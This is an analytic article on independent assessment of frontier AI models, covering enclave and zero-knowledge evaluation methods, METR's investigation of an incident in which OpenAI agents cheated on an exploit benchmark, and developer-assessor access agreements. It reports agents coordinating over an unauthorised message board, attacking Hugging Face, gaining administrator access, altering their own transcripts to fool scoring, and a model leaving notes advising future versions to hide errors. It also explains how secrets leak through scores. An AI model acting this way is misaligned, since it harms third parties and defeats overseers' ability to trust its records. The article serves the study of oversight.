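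This time both sides had secrets to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google DeepMind was unable to see the prompts or responses. The technical paper supports a weaker claim. Google's engineers couldn't practically rebuild the model from open-source parts, so the enclave contained some proprietary code that AVERI could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild parts of the operating system to confirm their hashes, and Google's services signed and verified the hardware report.

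The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud company would need the chip maker's help to break in, and the two have little reason to conspire. In this trial, Google ran the cloud, owned the model, supplied uninspected code and helped verify the result. The test still protects well against accidental leaks, such as prompts ending up in a training set because of a forgotten log. It is weaker evidence that Google couldn't have read the prompts if it had tried. Running the same test on another company's cloud, with independent verification, would address much of this weakness. *Double Blind Evals* gives neither the scores nor the number of prompts, so it provides evidence about the procedure but not about how safe Gemini is.

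Other organisations are adopting the approach. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations that use the same software. In medicine, hospitals can't share patient data and companies won't share their models. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that tests the models on the data without exposing either.

### What does an enclave cost?

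Enclaves on suitable AI chips appear to slow a model down only slightly. Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% overhead, which they didn't measure in their trial. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports up to 98% of normal speed on the newer Blackwell chips, but NVIDIA sells these chips and 98% is the best case. Workloads made up of many small operations slow down more, because preparing each operation securely takes extra time.

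Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, made their own measurements on much less suitable hardware. They used an enclave in Amazon's cloud without access to a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs AI models. To fit the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model into the enclave's memory, they stored its weights at only 4 bits each. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and responses to toxic messages, and then repeated the tests without an enclave.

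| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower, but each token cost 2.2 times as much because the researchers had to rent a machine twice as large. The lack of a GPU had a much larger effect. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of running on a GPU, but that figure matches an ordinary processor without an enclave. Based on their prices, the enclave itself cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 500-token reply takes four and a half minutes.

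The compressed model also answered fewer questions correctly. The enclave run scored 7.5 percentage points below the GPU run, partly because of the compression and partly because the enclave version could take in less text. An assessor who tests a reduced version to protect the weights may therefore underestimate the original model. Schnabl and colleagues have an enclave compress the model and sign a statement linking the two versions. This proves where the smaller model came from, but someone still has to show that the two behave alike.

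In their design, after the test, the enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the result, and a public log stores the statement. Anyone who later uses the model through another enclave gets a signed statement that their reply came from the model that got that result. This would show whether the tested model is the one people use, if the developer were willing to run its public service in enclaves. Miller reports that OpenAI was testing enclave-based private inference in November 2026.

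The largest models are still hard to fit in an enclave. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, whereas the H100 in the Gemini trial had 80. NVIDIA's newer systems can extend an enclave across up to eight chips. Testing models too large for eight chips would require clusters of protected machines, which Trask and colleagues list as future work.

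### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about a model without revealing the model's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then runs the model on a test and produces a proof that, for example, the model with the committed weights scored 83% on the test. Unlike with an enclave, the verifier doesn't have to trust a chip maker.

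Many systems work by turning the whole calculation into an equation between two polynomials, which holds everywhere only if every step was correct. The verifier picks a random point and checks the equation there. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if the verifier chooses among *N* possible points, the chance that a false calculation passes is at most:

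*d* / *N*

If *d* is a trillion and *N* is 10^76, this probability is one in 10^64. Additional cryptographic techniques hide the weights and stop the developer from choosing its polynomials after learning the point.

Producing the proof takes far more work than running the model. Proving took about 44 minutes per token for the small model mentioned earlier, so a 300-token reply would take more than nine days. The arithmetic a standard language model does per token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needs at least about ten times as much proving with the same method. Schnabl and colleagues chose enclaves partly because earlier proof systems were orders of magnitude slower.

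Those figures are a poor guide to the latest methods. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presents FlashProve, a new system that produces zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that a verifier can check without exchanging messages with the prover. The developer commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. This would let a user detect a reseller that had substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker who had altered the response in transit.

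Even if these proofs become faster, they won't keep the assessor's questions secret from the developer, which has to run the model on the questions to produce the proof. Bucknall and colleagues point out that two earlier proposals for zero-knowledge audits assumed that the model's owner could see the whole audit. The developer can commit to its weights before the assessor reveals the questions, so that it can't tune that model to them. But the questions are no longer secret afterwards, and the assessor needs new ones for the next model.

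### What can still leak

An enclave can't protect secrets that the agreed results reveal. A dishonest assessor could write test code that hides part of the model in the score. A score stored as a 64-bit number can carry eight bytes of secret data. Stealing the compressed Llama model, which occupies about 4 gigabytes, would therefore take around 500 million scores, which is impractical. But stealing a confidential system prompt of 240 characters would take only 30. Rounding every score to a whole percentage would raise that to nearly 300, and the developer can also limit the number of runs.

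The developer can also learn from the results. If it receives a score for each of 27 variants, it can pick the variant that suits the test without seeing the questions. The assessor should therefore limit repeated attempts and not tell the developer which questions the model got wrong.

If the enclave releases only a score, nobody can later check how it reached that score. In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave releases a single combined result after the test. The signed statement proves that the agreed code produced this number, but a reviewer who suspects that the code marked refusals as failures has no transcripts to rescore. In the Gemini trial, AVERI received the replies in encrypted form, which allows rescoring but gives AVERI a sensitive file to protect. If the developer objects, the enclave could encrypt the transcripts before shutting down, using a split key as in the escrow arrangement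 described earlier.

The hardware has weaknesses too. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to get secrets out of enclaves, for example by measuring how long operations take or physically interfering with a machine's memory. Chip makers fix many of these flaws, and each side can refuse to use a machine with outdated firmware. But an attacker who has already extracted a chip's signing key can forge reports that look exactly like real ones. Physical attacks are a particular worry when the machine is in the developer's building, because the developer is one of the parties the enclave is meant to keep out. Keeping the machine at a neutral site reduces that risk.

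Running the same test on chips from several makers makes the result harder to fake, because an attacker would have to break all of them. But it also makes the model weights and test questions easier to steal, because they are on every machine and an attacker needs to break only one. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. A developer with very valuable weights would probably choose one well-studied platform.

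Attestation also gives no protection against faulty code. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security company's review of an enclave system that Meta built to process private messages. The reviewers found 28 problems, eight of them serious enough that an attacker might have bypassed the privacy protections. The hardware would still have signed an accurate report of the flawed code. Both sides therefore need to pay for a security review before the first test and another when the code changes.

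According to NVIDIA, the hardware check typically happens once, when the enclave starts. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help test very capable models, because a model that altered its test environment would change the hash and stop the run. The run would stop only if something measured the software again while the test was under way.

### Investigations and interviews

Enclaves suit tests that people can write down in advance, but mistakes are hard to find when neither side can see everything. Suppose a formatting error makes the model misread every question. The assessor sees poor answers but can't inspect the model to find out why, and the developer could spot the error but can't see the questions. Trying out the code on mock versions of the model and questions first catches some of these errors.

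Investigators often don't know what to ask next until they have read the last answer. In the 2024 trial, people needed almost 27 minutes to prepare and approve one simple test. At that rate, 50 follow-up questions would take more than 22 hours of joint calls, and each request would show the developer what the investigator suspected. Approving a general search tool once would be faster, but a tool flexible enough for an investigation could also be used to extract secrets.

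Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. For example, it could read a developer's internal messages inside an enclave and report whether anyone had raised a particular safety concern. The investigator would depend on the AI to identify the relevant messages. A short summary could omit the only message that contradicted the developer's account, and the investigator couldn't detect the omission without the originals.

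An enclave can't hide an interviewer's questions from the person answering them, who may repeat them to a manager. The developer can ask for a lawyer to attend, which protects its secrets but may make staff less candid. For interviews and internal documents, a clean team on the developer's premises is usually more practical than an enclave, provided the developer doesn't choose the team's members or decide alone which of their notes can leave.

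## What did the outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show about evidence?

In a METR report published on 26 August 2026, two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, give an unusually full account of this kind of on-site work. They describe how they investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices and what they could not establish.

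In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into software using one specified flaw. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a shared software store where they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the benchmark would score them. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. It had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder.

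### What OpenAI let the investigators examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood investigated the incident but could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI didn't pay METR for the work but gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

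OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the software store that day, but checking this claim was out of scope. The end date has better support. OpenAI said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July, Hugging Face separately reported cutting off the agents' access that day, and the transcripts matched these accounts.

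These dates excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an OpenAI team had already noticed an agent using a message board in late May. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, told reporters that the compromise of OpenAI's systems was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way (Fortune, 2026).

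Within those dates, the investigators had to answer seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The findings are therefore detailed evidence about one week but weak evidence about the whole incident. OpenAI published its own 38-page report on the same day, covering two months in less depth. METR hadn't seen that report beforehand, so the investigation doesn't confirm its claims.

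### How the investigators found missing transcripts

OpenAI planned a single two-day visit but invited the team back twice, for six days in total. The evidence was very different by the end.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 reconstructed entries; a full copy arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
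| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | Full copy | Most of the relevant activity turned out to be missing |
| 15–16 August | 1,196, partly overlapping with the first set; about 1,300 in total | Full copy | Most of the relevant activity covered |

The full copy of the message board contained 1.2 million entries. Agents had split long files into fragments, so the entries amounted to a little over 70,000 messages and files.

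OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. To check what this search had missed, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for each message's author among the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the team could find the author for only three of those. The check was like comparing an agent's own log with a mail gateway's, because a message with no author in the set means that a transcript is missing.

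Fifteen messages is a very small sample. Three out of 15 is consistent with the set covering anywhere from 7% to 45% of the activity, and a more careful search by OpenAI later found six of the authors. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them and estimated the coverage at roughly 30% after allowing for matches the search had missed.

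The test seems to have changed what OpenAI was willing to share. On 3 August the investigators had asked for broader data but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI chose that option, saying the full data would take a long time to assemble. On 12 August it sent them its 30% estimate and invited them back to examine a larger set.

This time OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained both the message board's address and the two letters with which agents began their messages. A simple rule like this makes it much easier for an outsider to work out what has been left out. The team repeated its test and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them. It linked another six to an agent in the set and could not find an author for the remaining one.

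METR concluded that the agents in this set had written well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The second figure is lower because some transcripts stop early and others have gaps where an agent's container (the isolated environment it ran in) was reset to an earlier state. Of the 100 messages sampled, 93 were fully traced, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 97%.

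The test couldn't detect an agent that took part in the attack without posting on the board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though the team's searches suggested that this was a small share of the total. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* noted earlier reporting that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites for unauthorised messages. Some or all of that may have happened outside the agreed dates. Even so, the 90% applies to one message board in one week and doesn't measure how much of the whole incident outsiders have examined.

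The extra data changed the findings as well as the investigators' confidence in them. After the second visit, the investigators still didn't know how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in messages, was a stage of some project. On the third visit, they learned that it usually referred to one agent, which had sent hundreds of work assignments to others. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team understood some of the most important aspects of the agents' organisation only on its last day there.

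### Can a transcript still be evidence if its subject altered it?

On the third visit, the investigators also found that the agents under study had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the investigators had published a report after the first visit, they would probably have treated every transcript as accurate.

The investigators found 96 altered transcripts and think the true number is somewhat higher, because their search missed several cases they found in other ways. All the alterations they saw were small and obvious tests. Where agents explained their reasons, they said they wanted to fool the benchmark's scoring system and didn't mention fooling people.

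As with aider's false records, a hash would not have helped, because the agents changed the record as it was being made. A transcript can still be good evidence, but an assessor needs to treat the model's reasoning and the commands it wrote separately from the record of what the computer then did. The alterations affected records of actions, and a separate search found no sign that agents had falsified their reasoning to fool the scorer. In this incident, the reasoning helped expose false records because agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. An assessor who receives only the actions loses this check, and a future model might write less candidly.

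METR couldn't rule out alterations that left no trace. It thinks they are unlikely, because agents would probably have made some moderately ambitious attempts before managing a perfect one, and it found no such attempts. The argument is sensible, but it depends on the same kind of search that had already missed several simpler cases.

The message board raises a similar problem. Agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages before then. The investigators saw only failed attempts to do this and thought important changes were unlikely, but they had no transcripts from 19 July. Regularly copying the board to a system that agents couldn't reach would have removed most of this doubt.

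The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct in the time available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example by checking the computer's clock. To test the method, they hid known times one at a time and predicted each from those around it. Across about 139,000 attempts, half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was wrong by about nine hours. The test favoured stretches where known times were close together, so errors elsewhere may be larger. The clock readings also came from the same records that agents had learned to alter, so the most valuable check was probably a comparison with exact times for 20 actions, which OpenAI supplied from its own records. The estimates were within a few minutes of those times.

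In a post on 6 October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record what AI systems do as security-critical infrastructure. For an assessor, this means asking whether the system under assessment could write to each log and, if it could, looking for a separate record.

### The model that nobody could run

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI called a "highly-persistent internal model". The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

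Cutting off access to a model that has just attacked another company is a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the investigators from running experiments. With access, they could have given the model the same tasks with solvable targets, or removed the message board, and checked whether it still behaved the same way. Answering OpenAI's own question about whether the benchmark had contributed requires this kind of comparison. The team could only argue from the transcripts that impossible tasks had led agents to look for ways to cheat. That argument is convincing, but it doesn't show how often the model would cheat on a task it could solve, or whether it would do something worse in another setting.

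The investigators also weren't allowed to pursue some promising explanations. For example, one OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate with each other in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's instructions so readily. OpenAI encrypted the model and didn't say it had deleted it, so someone could still run experiments to test these explanations later in a sealed environment, if OpenAI agreed.

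### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged one million each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. Its speed depended on OpenAI, which raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

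The team ran 12 searches across the whole set, each for one type of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another copy of the model then read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote up the results. The team checked what it could, but the AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for several searches the team didn't have time to read much of it.

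The agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a search for agents that had thought about alerting a human, between three and six of the ten results were real.

The model also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The AI that wrote this up didn't make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. A second AI, asked to review the case, suggested that the first AI might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Greenblatt jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", and Wijk described the AI analysis to The Indian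 Express as "very credulous".

Critics objected that one of the models involved in the attack had read the evidence about it, and that if such models were inclined to protect each other, the method would fail when it mattered most. The investigators accept much of this. They say they found no specific case of the model lying but aren't confident they would have noticed, and they warn that reading so many transcripts about collusion might have encouraged the model to collude. They reply that no team could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, though they think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

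That reply justifies using AI but not relying on a single model. An open-weight model from another developer could have reread a sample on OpenAI's premises, without sending secrets to a competitor. The team could also have planted transcripts with known misbehaviour among the real ones and counted how many the AI found. This would have given them a measured error rate to report with each result.

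The objection applies to some findings more than others. When a person has confirmed a passage in the original, as with many of the report's quotations, the general reliability of the AI that found it hardly matters. It matters much more for findings that something was rare or absent, because nobody checks the passages that the AI doesn't flag. These include the reassuring finding that agents very seldom reasoned about hiding their actions from people. OpenAI's own searches hadn't found anything notable by then either, but they were unfinished, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in finding nothing.

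### Redactions and incentives

OpenAI agreed at the start that the team could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Such statements are now common in reports on secret evidence. In a September letter to OpenAI, US Senator Josh Hawley complained that the company had "redacted many important details" about the incident, according to Reuters. The statement and Hawley's complaint could both be correct, because the statement covers only information that was important for answering seven narrow questions.

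The limit of 30 raw snippets of reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report, was most harmful where the evidence was unclear. One agent had reasoned about whether it could stage a legitimate-looking success on its task. The passage wasn't among the 30, and the investigators left it out entirely because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it. Ambiguous passages, unlike clear ones, are of little use as evidence unless people can read the original text and debate what it means.

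Some redactions hid the investigators' own reasoning. METR calculated from the timing of container resets that the resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity on the board. It then lowered the estimate to 3–4%, and OpenAI redacted the reasons for the change. The lower figure makes the evidence look more complete. It fits with the message test, in which two of the 100 messages came from periods lost to resets, but readers can't check the correction.

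Restricting the work to OpenAI's offices also limited what the investigators could check. They wrote and revised much of the report elsewhere, where they could no longer consult the evidence. In one place they joined two halves of a message because the context suggested that the halves belonged together. In another they couldn't confirm whether an agent had run an experiment it had agreed to. An assessor working this way could at least ask to take away hashes of the files, so that anyone who later returned to the evidence could confirm that it hadn't changed.

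METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that it knew it risked discouraging them from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It still stands by its claims and conclusions.

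The report's content partly supports that defence. It contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, and it is more critical of its own methods than most research papers are. But the defence covers only what the report says, and readers still can't tell which passages became milder or less prominent. Those changes affect what people take away from 91 pages. A dated list of the changes OpenAI requested, kept in the working papers with the team's reason for accepting or rejecting each one, would let a later reviewer judge how much the pressure mattered.

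### The access METR had asked for

METR published its proposals for investigating such incidents on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. It wanted AI companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The access it received fell well short of what it had proposed, as summarised by The Decoder.

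| What METR proposed | What it got from OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents; no access to the internal model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | A selected minority at first; by the last visit, a bit over 90% of activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
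| AI searches of the training data, for example to count similar incidents | Out of scope |
| For deeper investigations, removing parts of the training data to see what changes | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI gave the most access to the records and interviews that show what happened, and refused or excluded nearly everything that could show why it happened. METR had suggested that a narrow first investigation could give the public basic facts quickly, and the August report does that well. Explaining the behaviour and testing whether OpenAI's fixes work would require a second investigation with access to the model and its training data.

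Outside researchers have had longer access for other work. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. By then METR was also investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In November, several developers signed agreements on outside assessment.

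METR has asked developers for more openness as well as more access. Its president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September and called on companies and the government to publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Routine disclosure would give investigators a record to compare with what the developer chose to show them.

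## Who decides what assessors may see and whom they may talk to?

METR and OpenAI agreed on the dates, the questions and the place of work before the investigators had read any transcripts. Most outside assessments of AI companies start with this kind of agreement. They are largely voluntary, so the developer can set conditions, and an assessor who rejects them may get no access. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and several assessors publicly described their terms, so outsiders can compare what the company promised with what it agreed to.

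### What an assessment agreement settles

An agreement first sets the scope (the questions, models and period the assessor will examine) and then the access (the evidence the assessor gets for answering those questions). The two can easily fail to match. For example, a company might invite an assessor to judge whether its training encourages deception, but show only the last stage of training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the other terms unusually clearly. Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Its staff may use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI runs only internally. They may also read raw chain of thought, selected test materials, many transcripts and the safety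 case documents. OpenAI must approve each person and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace, but Transluce accepts no payment.

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes any disagreement first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee is part of the organisation under assessment, although Transluce describes it as independent. Disputes also need to be settled quickly, because one that took two weeks would use up a third of the pilot.

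Other terms control what people do with the information. When METR and Redwood stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring system in summer 2026, their two researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, which typically delay a person's move to a competitor. Assessors need protection as well, and because Transluce plans to run some of its own tests on OpenAI's systems, it needs a promise that OpenAI won't train on them.

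Most agreements also let the developer review the report before publication. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post (METR, 2026). In November Transluce got editorial control, subject to redactions and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models.

### OpenAI's four agreements

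OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes much of the announcement and of Apollo's account.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Agreed claims, models and periods only; OpenAI authorises staff contacts |
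| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run; a second assessment depends on agreeing its scope |
| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Nothing published about internal-only models |
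| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses.

Apollo will send six researchers to OpenAI for four months. The arrangement's terms on withheld information are the most detailed. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold material because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to do so merely because the material could be unfavourable.

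That promise is valuable but hard to check, because a file can be both damaging and commercially sensitive. For example, a record showing that OpenAI had rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes would also show how OpenAI designs its rewards. OpenAI could withhold the record, citing intellectual property, and Apollo could not tell whether that was the real reason. OpenAI has volunteered some bad news of this kind, reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave notes advising future versions to hide errors from users.

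METR can set its own priorities within the assessment and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. But OpenAI limited the work to one training run, the largest, and said in a footnote that this was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The largest run is a sensible place to start, though a smaller one might have produced a worse model.

Goodfire's work is hard to count as assurance because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. That is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

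### Did OpenAI give the access it promised?

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The November agreements fall short of that standard, and Transluce says so about its own. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

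Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on much of what outsiders examine. It also objected that OpenAI had given each assessor different terms, but that alone isn't a serious flaw, because different questions call for different evidence. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had chosen good assessors, but he noted a more serious problem, which is that none of them would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor would need broad access to decisions and internal discussions to do that.

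OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to people who weren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Reuters has reported that AI companies worry about evaluators carrying secrets to rivals.

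These are good reasons to start with a small pilot, but Altman could have given all of them in September. The negotiations were already difficult before the announcement. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who left OpenAI around the start of October, later wrote that during his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge, and says nobody had a good answer.

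One problem is that "employee-like" access is vague. Companies restrict what their own staff can see, and a salesperson and a safety researcher have very different access. METR suggested a more useful test in October, which Mother Jones quotes. Ideally, an outside researcher would have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's simulation tools. An agreement could name a specific job at the company and list any differences between the assessor's access and that employee's.

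In December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed over the scope of an assessment and the access assessors had been given. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI was treating "part of the training of a model" as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

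Both descriptions may be accurate, since the largest run is still only part of a model's training. Whether that run is enough depends on the claim being assessed. Apollo has to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. A single training example that rewarded subversion could refute the first claim, but confirming it requires evidence about every stage of training that might have encouraged subversion.

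In a memo, Nightingale called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. However, neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Transluce's agreement would make such a dispute easier to judge, because Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

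### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators before OpenAI did. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that the evaluators will use their employee-level access to watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. They can also check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, the task missing from OpenAI's first four agreements. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work.

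Anthropic's promise is broader than those in OpenAI's agreements, but Anthropic has yet to carry out most of it. The company acknowledged that many details were unsettled and that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* said in November that OpenAI seemed to be the first to put the idea into practice. Critics can therefore examine OpenAI's restrictions, but they may not learn Anthropic's until evaluators describe working under them.

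The choice of Accenture drew a separate objection. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and it has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose much more than one contract if a harsh report damaged the relationship. US independence rules prohibit most direct business relationships between a financial auditor and a client for this reason.

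Anthropic's case for Accenture is that the firm knows how businesses use AI. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, far more than a small non-profit could. The deal isn't exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. A second assessor with no business ties would reduce the conflict of interest by examining some of the same claims, but Accenture's own work would still be subject to it.

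### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, partly in work that involved an outside evaluation organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story, named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety or alignment.

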